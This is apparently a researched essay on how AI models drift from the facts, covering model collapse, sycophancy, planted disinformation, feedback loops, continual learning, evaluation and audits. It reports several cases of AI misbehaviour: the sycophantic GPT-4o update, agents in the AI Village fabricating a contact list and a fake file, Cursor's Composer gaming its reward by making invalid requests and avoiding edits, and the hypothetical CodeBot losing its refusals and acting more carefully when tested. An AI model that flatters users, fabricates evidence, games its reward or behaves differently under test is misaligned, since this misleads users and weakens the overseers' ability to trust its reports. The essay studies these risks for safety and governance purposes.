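Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a case closer to collecting text from the web, where each new batch mixes real and generated data and nobody can tell them apart. If the program keeps all its data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/*n* of the true value, where *n* is the size of the first real sample. For 100 patients that is 98%, against 37% when the program discards its data. To reach the true value, the program needs a continuing supply of real data. If *r*ₜ is the real share of batch *t* and *w*ₜ is that batch's share of everything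 collected so far, the estimates converge on the truth exactly when

*r*₁*w*₁ + *r*₂*w*₂ + *r*₃*w*₃ + … = ∞

Any fixed share of real data is enough for convergence. With batches of equal size, the share can even shrink like 1/log *t*, but not as fast as 1/√*t*. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, so a developer with limited time still gains from finding more real data.

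Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier results implied. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that steadily reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. The conflict with Turgeman and Tirer probably arises because they assume that the program never discards anything.

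In the largest experiment, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models with up to three billion weights. Models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style passages that another model had written from scratch did worse, in a pattern that collapse theory predicts. Rephrased pages may do better because they still carry what a person originally wrote. But each model trained only once, so the experiment could not show what happens over several generations.

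*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Models improved greatly over the same period, so total collapse looks unlikely as long as developers keep their old data and filter new data. A more realistic worry is that models will lose rare facts, which could be hard to notice. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage of repeated training on generated text in which factual accuracy falls but the writing stays fluent. A dosing assistant at that stage would sound as competent as before but do worse on patients with unusual conditions.

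### Training for approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise whenever approval is part of the reward. Suppose users who are wrong about a dose approve 50% of the answers that correct them and 80% of the answers that agree with them. Training on those ratings makes agreement more likely, and more ratings of the same kind strengthen the effect. The reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* had the same problem, because its training also rewarded it for saying what a person already believed.

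The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.

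Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested a related cause by training five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies. The training did not reward the models for agreeing with falsehoods, but the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

Measured rates of sycophancy depend on what researchers count. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers when challenged in 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. They moved away from the facts, replacing a right answer with a wrong one, in only about 15% of all cases.

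Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic replies became more certain they were in the right and less willing to mend a quarrel. They also rated those replies as better. A developer who relies on users' ratings will therefore tend to reward sycophancy, even if it harms the users.

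All these models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The test is still useful, and a hospital could run it cheaply. Staff would ask the assistant for each dose twice, once neutrally and once after a doctor has suggested a wrong figure, and count how often the suggestion changes a correct answer.

### Planted sources

Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood can publish it where it will end up in the model's training data or search results. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit the sites. Several researchers concluded that the network aims its articles at software rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

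In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 responses, and 56 responses linked to the network's articles. In August, NewsGuard's regular audit, which covers false news claims from all sources, found that chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, the rate at which the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

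*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found a very different result. About 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to warn that the claim was unconfirmed or false. The references mostly came up on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, which researchers call data voids. On those subjects, a search tool may return a Pravda page simply because it finds little else.

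The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to spread it, so two-thirds of its questions pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. *Talking Points* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group in London, suggests how much this matters. It reported that four chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a tenth of responses to neutral questions, about a quarter of responses to malicious ones, and about 18% of responses overall. The studies also differed in their chatbots, their claims and what they counted, since a chatbot can cite a source without repeating a falsehood.

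NewsGuard's 33% is closer to the result of a stress test, while the 5% is closer to what a curious user might see. Neither is the error rate for ordinary questions, because both studies chose subjects on which disinformation was circulating. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents tested a trigger for gibberish, so it does not show whether such documents can change what a model says about a war.

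These studies also don't show how the false claims got into the chatbots' answers. A chatbot may have learned a claim in training or found it through search. A tester could find out by asking the same questions with search switched off. If the false claim disappears, the developer can immediately block the site it came from in search results, but if it remains, the developer may have to retrain the model.

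### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can be wrong because people acted on it. If a hospital's model warns that a ward's patients are at high risk of kidney damage, staff will test their blood more often, and fewer of them will develop it than the model predicted. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called this performative prediction. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that this is normal for any model an institution acts on.

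Let *q* be the share of patients that the model expects to suffer kidney damage. Suppose the share who actually do is

*D*(*q*) = 0.30 − 0.5*q*

With no forecast at all, 30% come to harm. A model trained on those records forecasts 30%, staff respond, and the real rate falls to 15%. The hospital retrains the model, which now forecasts 15%. Staff relax, and the rate rises to 22.5%. The next forecasts lead to rates of 18.75% and about 20.6%, and the figures settle at 20%. This is a stable point, a forecast that comes true once people have acted on it:

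*q*\* = *D*(*q*\*)

In the general definition, a model's settings θ\* are stable if no other settings would have a lower average error on the data that results from using θ\*. Retraining reaches the stable point in this example because staff respond by only half as much as the forecast changes. If they responded by more than the forecast changed, the forecasts would swing further from the stable point with each retraining.

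At the stable point the model is perfectly calibrated on average, but it can still mislead people. If a new manager takes 20% to be the patients' risk without the extra blood tests and cancels them, 30% of patients will be harmed. The stable forecast is also not the best one for patients, because a false forecast of 40% would frighten staff into bringing the rate of harm down to 10%.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients a model predicts will do badly, those patients will do badly, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still score well after release. It also shows that, for certain treatment decisions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has changed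 nothing.

The classic real case is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. De Unánue and Sobrino recount MacKenzie and Millo's finding that the model "made itself true" as traders adopted it. Market prices departed from the formula after the crash of 1987. De Unánue and Sobrino also describe a clinic's model for predicting which HIV patients will stop attending. Staff contact the patients it flags, and the results enter the records used to train the next model. This feedback loop certainly exists, but they do not estimate how much it distorted later forecasts. Such estimates are difficult because, once everyone uses a model, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

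### Agents that lose touch with the facts together

AI agents increasingly work in groups that share files, messages and memory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "shared-understanding drift" for cases where a group's common vocabulary, habits and records gradually stop matching the facts or the task. The report distinguishes drift from a cascade, in which one agent's error passes down a chain, and from false consensus, in which agents agree on a wrong answer when they have to decide something. Drift can happen even when each agent reasons correctly from what it has been given.

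The main example is the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people and asked the others to look it up. A Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

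The case is well documented, but it began with something one agent made up, so it is not a pure example of drift. Reid and colleagues describe it as a cascade that hardened into drift. The group already mixed models from different companies, a common remedy meant to keep models from sharing the same errors, so the case also casts doubt on that remedy.

There is laboratory evidence that drift can occur without an initial falsehood. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes a speaker and a listener that learned together to identify pictures. Even when the speaker's language was fluent and fitted the pictures, the two developed conventions of their own, so their messages meant something slightly different to them than to a person. In one set-up the trained listener chose correctly 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the human measure. These were small systems trained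 for one game, so the size of the gap does not carry over to today's agents.

Marchal and colleagues use a similar phrase, "epistemic drift", for a much larger danger, one that affects the knowledge a whole society relies on, including what people learn from agents. Reid and colleagues are concerned only with a group of agents and its task. In one of Marchal and colleagues' scenarios, which combines several of the causes above, agents acting on a false market prediction make trades that cause it to come true, or publish material that appears to come from many independent sources. Marchal and colleagues also expect that cooperating agents may develop languages and standards of evidence that people cannot follow. These are forecasts, and nobody has shown that drift among agents has changed what a society believes.

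However, some of the conditions for it are appearing. Reid and colleagues cite research on the online tools that agents use, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If agents write most of the tools that other agents consult, an error in one tool could reach many organisations that have no other connection. Reid and colleagues say that no one has yet observed agents taking over such public infrastructure at scale.

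The remedies all bring in something from outside the group. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly checking the agents' facts and terms against an external source, and labeling shared files to show which ones an agent generated and which ones someone has verified. Such a label would have shown that Claude Sonnet had just created the empty mailing list. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events, letting them rely only on terms they apply the same way, and repeating the test later to catch drift. This cut disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. But two agents can apply a term the same way and both be wrong, so the test also needs a referee who knows what really happened.

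### Where each cause would show up

An auditor who had a model's full training record and could test the model against the facts would find some of these causes more easily than others.

| Cause | Training record | Tests against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Training on model output | Yes, if it labels generated data | Yes, on rare facts and unusual cases |
| Training for approval | Yes, as a reward based on ratings | Yes, by adding a user's wrong opinion to the question |
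| Planted sources in training data | Only if someone recognises them | Yes, with search switched off |
| Planted sources found by search | No | Yes, with search switched on |
| Drift among agents | No, because it can happen without any change to the weights | Only by testing the whole group at work |
| Predictions that change outcomes | No | Not once the forecasts are stable |

The labels on generated data are a weak point because text from the web seldom has them, and software can restore them only in part. For *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. A separate test still told generated text from human text almost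 perfectly, but the human text all came from one collection of old filings.

Knowing the source may not help a developer choose better data either. Armstrong trained a model on its own output for three rounds, keeping half of the passages each time. Choosing them by the source classifier's score or by how predictable they were to another model made no detectable difference to how fast the model got worse. With only five runs for each method, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about a fifth of the average decline.

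When predictions have reached a stable point, the records are accurate and the forecasts match the outcomes, but neither shows how many patients would have been harmed if staff had never seen the forecasts. To find out, a hospital would have to hide the forecasts from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. It could justify doing so only while it was unsure whether the forecasts help.

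## When the model keeps learning after release

A hospital can test whether a model's forecasts help patients by hiding them from some of its staff, but the result applies only to the version it tested. If the model keeps learning from the hospital's doctors, next month's version may behave differently. Researchers use the term continual learning for systems that keep learning after deployment, through stored memory or changes to their weights. Such a system could learn about a new drug label without waiting for the next release, but its test results go out of date at a rate that is hard to predict.

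### What can change, and for how long

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning. Their mildest level is learning within a single session.

| Level | What changes after release | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that treats every question as its first |
| Within a session | The text the model is working from | Until the session ends | A long conversation with ChatGPT |
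| Stored memory | Notes, files or instructions kept outside the model | Across sessions | Memory in ChatGPT and Claude |
| Changing weights | The model itself | Until later training changes it again | Cursor's coding models come closest |

Most assistants now learn within a session and keep some memory between sessions, while their weights stay fixed. In February, S&P Global (2026) described this as normal for generative AI products. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) still described such a model as a future development. Patel doubts that written notes can replace this kind of learning, and compares them to a line of beginners who each try the saxophone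 once and leave advice for the next.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much more often than most. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the model learns from the suggestions that people accept or reject. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

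0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new set of weights and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. But the reward measures only whether programmers accept a suggestion, and they can accept insecure code.

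In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. It first tests that each one is not significantly worse. Composer is a borderline case of continual learning because each version's weights stay fixed while people use it. Even so, an outside evaluation that took two weeks could be 67 versions out of date when published.

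Other companies want the same kind of feedback. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes one, Trajectory, which logs the failures of its customers' AI products and uses them to improve openly available models. According to the article, success is easier to judge in coding, where a program either runs or doesn't, than in some other industries.

### How the answers go out of date

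Suppose a doctor tells a dosing assistant that the ward prefers the upper end of the range for cefepime, and the assistant saves a note. A test of a fresh copy no longer describes the assistant this doctor uses. If 1,000 doctors each have their own notes, the hospital is in effect running 1,000 different assistants. Staff can delete a note, but if the preference had changed the model's weights, they could not reliably remove it, as with the customer-support corrections.

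Changes to the weights affect all three answers. The assistant may know things that pre-release tests did not cover. It has also learned from conversations since release, so the original training record is incomplete. Its knowledge may become more accurate if doctors' corrections teach it the new fluorouracil label, or less accurate if the doctors are mistaken.

Fazl Barez describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

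Over the next six months, security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Some say they are security professionals who need the code to test a system's defences, and many of them are telling the truth. Because CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less often. The feedback would still favour fewer refusals if most of those users were lying, because attackers are also satisfied when they get working malware. CodeBot might also learn to recognise when it is being tested and be more careful then than in ordinary use.

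Barez offers CodeBot as an illustration and gives no measurements. The closest evidence comes from simpler settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite studies in which language models' safeguards weakened over a long conversation, and cases of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one subject makes a model worse at others. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities, so it could lose them in the same way. This evidence makes the CodeBot story plausible but does not show how quickly it would happen. Barez thinks continual learning at scale is still fairly distant for the leading models, while *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that it may be closer than people commonly assume.

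Barez writes that an evaluation of such a model has a half-life. Suppose each update has a one in 1,000 chance of making a given finding false. Half of the findings would be false after about 693 updates, which is 144 days at one update every five hours. If the chance were one in 100, it would take about two weeks. Nobody has measured this rate for a real product, and it probably differs between findings. For example, a finding that a model can do basic arithmetic should stay true longer than a finding that it will contradict a user.

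### Testing how a system changes

Repeating every test after every update would be impossible. Checking 3,000 doses at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and Composer could go through 50 versions in that time. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the path a system takes as it learns, which they call its trajectory.

Let *z*ₛₜ be the system's state after turn *t* of session *s*. The state includes the conversation so far, any stored memories, and the weights. When someone asks a question *x*, the system draws its answer *y* from the probabilities

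*p*(*y* | *z*ₛₜ, *x*)

The question, the answer and any feedback *r* then produce the next state:

*z*′ = *U*(*z*ₛₜ, *x*, *y*, *r*)

where *U* is the system's rule for learning. A frozen system always stays in its first state, *z*₀₀, so its probabilities depend only on the question.

The state is too large to interpret directly, and the states of two systems may not be comparable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise it in a behaviour profile, *b*ₛₜ, which scores what the system can do and what it tends to do. Suppose the dosing assistant recommends a dose within the reference range in 95% of cases, and keeps to a correct dose 90% of the time when a doctor suggests a wrong one. Its profile at release is (0.95, 0.90). If six months later it is (0.96, 0.60), the assistant has become slightly more accurate but much more likely to give in to a doctor's mistake. A hospital that measured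 only accuracy would conclude that the assistant had improved.

The profile leaves out the tools the system can use and individual facts, such as a memorised billing record. If the assistant learned the wrong dose for one rare drug, both scores might stay the same. The method is therefore better at tracking behaviour than at listing everything a system has learned.

Before release, evaluators would put many copies of the system through long periods of simulated use. They could write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would switch off learning, test each copy, record the profile, and let the copy continue. If learning stayed on during the tests, the system might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

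The simulated histories would also provide training data for a monitor. The monitor would forecast a system's future profile from its current state and upcoming inputs, and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. After release, it could warn a hospital that an assistant is likely to become too agreeable, or that a series of messages looks like an attempt to manipulate the assistant. Bigelow and colleagues have already built a model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a conversation. Forecasting behaviour over months while the weights change is much harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues have proposed the larger scheme but not yet tested it.

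### Why good simulations cannot rule out a problem

The monitor works only if similar states lead to similar behaviour later. In a chaotic system they do not, because small differences grow exponentially. If two states start a distance *d*₀ apart, their distance after *t* sessions is roughly

*d*₀ × e^(λ*t*)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. Suppose the distance doubles every session. A difference of one millionth then grows to about 1 in 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason, even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

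A system can also have several stable end states, called attractors, and end up in a different one depending on where it starts. Imagine an assistant that picks three of its stored notes at random before each answer and follows the majority. It then saves a note of what it recommended. If a share *u* of the notes favours a high dose, the chance that most of the three do is

3*u*² − 2*u*³

If the assistant has many notes and each month's notes replace the previous month's, this formula gives the next month's share. In a hospital that starts with 60% of the notes favouring the high dose, more than 97% do after five months. In a hospital that starts at 40%, the share falls below 3%. Both hospitals installed the same product, but an evaluator who simulated only hospitals that started above 50% would never see the low-dose result.

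A single simulation that ends badly proves that a bad outcome is possible, but simulations that end well can't prove it impossible, because some untested history might still lead there. They can only limit how common bad outcomes are likely to be. By the rule of three, if 300 independent simulations all end well, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar hospitals would have a bad outcome, which still allows about 100 in 10,000 hospitals. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who would look for the rare series of messages that causes a bad outcome, and the effects may continue long after the messages stop.

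Pacchiardi and colleagues think both problems are plausible in AI systems but do not know how common or severe they are. They recommend using today's memory features to find out, and designing learning rules that make differences shrink over time. Such rules could make forecasts more reliable, but a system that settles easily may also be hard to move out of a bad state.

### Keeping the changes within limits

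To contain the problem, Barez suggests a drift limit, which would require the developer to test the system again if it moves further than a stated distance from the version that passed its tests. The choice of baseline is important because small losses can add up. Cursor compares each new version of Composer with the one before it. Suppose every update made a model 0.2% worse at some task, too little for the tests to detect. After 50 updates, or about ten days at Cursor's fastest pace, the model would be nearly 10% worse. Comparing it with the version at release would reveal the loss.

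Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned during deployment. Investigators could use them to look for the cause of a change in the model, as they could with records of initial training. If each user's copy learns separately, each would need its own log, and the logs could contain patients' details.

Another idea is to freeze the parts of a model that produce refusals and let only the other parts learn. But today's models aren't divided this way, and freezing some of the weights might not be enough anyway, because changes elsewhere can alter the activations that reach the frozen part. Interpretability tools for monitoring refusals are not yet mature, but Barez hopes they could check after every batch of updates whether the features behind refusals still work, perhaps before any change shows in the model's answers.

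Developers can also require each update to pass a test before it reaches users. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes an experimental system in which a working copy keeps learning while an approved version serves users. The working copy replaces the approved version only if it scores higher on recent data that neither has trained on. Xie compared the system with a standard method that discourages changes to important weights. In three of four cases, Xie's system did at least as well both at learning new tasks and at remembering old ones. In the fourth, the standard method adapted better. This is small-scale work by one independent researcher, and the safeguards assume a careless but honest operator.

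A gate protects only the qualities it tests. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because having the example discarded let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. A gate that tested only the quality of the edits might have missed this change, because the model was avoiding edits rather than making worse ones.

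When a bad update gets through, the developer can roll back to earlier weights, but that does not undo the advice the system has already given. The restored version may drift the same way again if the stored notes and the users' habits stay the same.

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose limits for robots that keep learning, and these limits do not depend on the robot's weights. When a robot is put to work, its operator fixes a written commitment that covers its purpose, what it may not do, which skills and bodies it may use, and who may update it. A hash of the commitment serves as the robot's identity. A separate program checks the effect of every action the robot proposes, such as which files it would change. The robot can learn freely within the commitment, but only the operator can widen it, by signing the change, and each signed change goes on a public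 record.

In a software test with 32 disguised attempts to get around the checking program, a check based on the names of actions let through 75% of them, while a program that traced what each action did let through none. Teaching the rule to three small models worked less well, because they became more cautious in general instead of learning the specific rule. Testing behaviour also had limits. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers to all 24 questions in a test meant to detect whether someone had swapped the model.

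The guarantee holds only if the checking program correctly identifies every effect, which no program can do for unrestricted actions. If there are too many requests, the operator could also sign them without reading them. Qin and colleagues built the systems they describe, and they know of no full demonstration over a robot's working life. For a dosing assistant, the commitment could prevent the software from ordering a drug without permission, but not from recommending the wrong dose, because the hospital has authorised it to give advice.

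### A new answer to an old question

People learn when to trust a tool by using it, so an update can cause trouble even if it improves the system on average. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine cases where a system answers the same question differently after an update and its expert users cannot tell why. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, or a record may exist that a doctor, for example, can't get to in time or can't understand.

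Their example is an imaginary system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months of use, a software upgrade changes the images from the hospitals' scanners, so the developer retrains the system on newer cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often. Four days later, a doctor unaware of the update wrongly keeps a patient under observation instead of sending them to the specialist centre. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor what had changed.

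US and EU rules already let developers get some planned changes approved in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley want to know which of the permitted changes users should hear about. They collect the system's measurements at time *t*, such as accuracy and stability, in a list *m*(*t*). The developer must tell users about an update when

Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

Here *t*₀ is the time of release, *t*ᵢ is the time of the update, Δ measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is a threshold that depends on the use. One simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute changes.

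The rule works only if the list includes the right measurements. Suppose elderly patients make up 10% of cases, and the system goes from recommending transfer for 30% of them to 45%. If nothing else changes, the overall transfer rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points. That is below a five-point threshold, so the developer would miss the change unless it measured elderly patients separately.

Ferrario and Hatherley would show emergency doctors a short notice on the screen where they make transfer decisions. The notice would include the date of the update and a warning that transfer advice for patients over 75 may have changed. Auditors would get a full record. The developer would also record any decision not to tell users, for others to review. This suits a system with separate updates. If every doctor's copy learned continuously, the developer would need to send individual notices, and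 frequent notices would soon become easy to ignore.

### A gate before release or regular inspections

Patel argues that continual learning will make a single check before release less and less meaningful. If a model updates every day from millions of work sessions, no clear point separates training from deployment. Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections if the government is going to evaluate models at all, and warns against fixing detailed rules before anyone knows what the technology will look like.

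Competition could make the gate harder to defend. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. A company whose models learned mainly from use would lose four months of learning by waiting that long, so it would want to release sooner. The example also shows a weakness in the gate, since a check at public release would have come after four months of internal use.

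Inspections have gaps too. With quarterly inspections, a fault that appears at a random time would last more than six weeks on average before the next one. A model updated every five hours could go through more than 400 versions between inspections, so testing only the current version would tell the inspector little about the others. The inspector would also need the update logs and the results from each gate. Fixed dates would give a developer time to prepare, a problem that automatic retesting after a large drift would reduce.

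In the earlier calculation about waiting, a six-week delay was worthwhile only if a flaw would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 54 weeks, or 5.4 weeks if the flaw did ten times as much harm. Quarterly inspections that reliably found the flaw would limit that time to 13 weeks, so the delay would be worthwhile only for the more harmful flaw. With equally reliable monthly inspections, it would not be worthwhile for either.

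This supports Patel when harm builds up slowly and people can repair it. The case for a gate is much stronger when a model could do serious damage in its first days, for example by helping with a large cyberattack. It is also stronger when the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The leading general-purpose models still have distinct releases, so the boundary that Patel expects to disappear remains useful for now.

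Keeping both is better, with a short check before release that focuses on severe or irreversible harm and later inspections that follow how the model changes. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Position* (2026) that continual learning and other gains after training weaken checks made before release. They want other forms of oversight to complement those checks rather than replace them. A rule could also avoid some of the rigidity Patel fears by requiring a new check after a stated amount of change, without specifying how the model learns.

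### Who is liable when users change the model

If a model causes harm after its users have changed it, a court has to decide who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent may have had no way to notice or prevent the change.

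The companies that know most about leading models now also control what those models can do, so they are an obvious target for regulation. Continual learning could move some of that control to people with far less expertise. Wilf-Townsend thinks there is a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately train a model to break the law. Responsibility is harder to assign when they do so unintentionally. Rules that apply only to models trained with above a certain amount of computing power could also fail to cover a smaller model that became dangerous through use. Rules about how a company behaves during development would have less effect on later changes.

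Responsibility for a harmful change should depend partly on whether users share one changing model or have separate copies. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Cursor trains such a model on its users' reactions, thousands of programmers influence the result, but Cursor chooses the reward, tests the new weights and releases them. Cursor is in a much better position to prevent a harmful change than Moonshot or any one programmer, so it should bear most of the responsibility if one occurs.

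If customers have separate copies of the model, more control could pass to them. Patel estimates that serving one person's own weights could be more than 100 times less efficient than serving weights shared by thousands of requests. If that is right, large organisations will get their own versions first. A hospital group could afford to test its version in ways a single doctor could not, so it is more reasonable to hold the group liable for what its staff taught the model. The developer would still be responsible for the learning rule and for any limits it failed to build in.

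To apply any of these rules, a court would need to know which changes came from the developer, the software company and the users. Someone would have to save the model's state at the time of the harm, along with the log of its updates. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual copies this closely could seriously invade users' privacy. A hospital could reduce that risk by keeping the log itself and releasing only the entries relevant to an injury, but it would hold evidence that might be used against it.

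## Independent auditors and what they are allowed to see

Developers can be tempted to leave out unfavorable evidence when they report on their own models, as a hospital might be when it keeps its own log of updates. An independent auditor can check a developer's claims against evidence the public can't see.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, published a review of this kind in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about using the model, but the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader without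 the survey responses could not have found. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but its own later tests supported it.

### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify much more confidence than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by the auditor's access and methods.

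| Level | Time and access | Methods | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to break safeguards, a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
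| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, samples of training data and logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, looking for sandbagging, checking that the deployed model is the tested one | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all weights and training data, and the right to examine any decision | Constant monitoring, thorough study of model internals, tracking of computing power | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
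| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also hardware, tamper-evident logs and visits at short notice | Several independent teams, inspection of chips, rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but it assumes the company isn't deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between rival countries. It could fail only if someone used an evasion method its designers had never thought of or exploited an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

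Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The team recommends AAL-1 for every developer near the frontier and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 it expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Several of its members work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing.

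Brundage and colleagues do not say which level would show what a model knows, how it learned it, or whether its knowledge agrees with the facts, but the access at each level allows some inferences.

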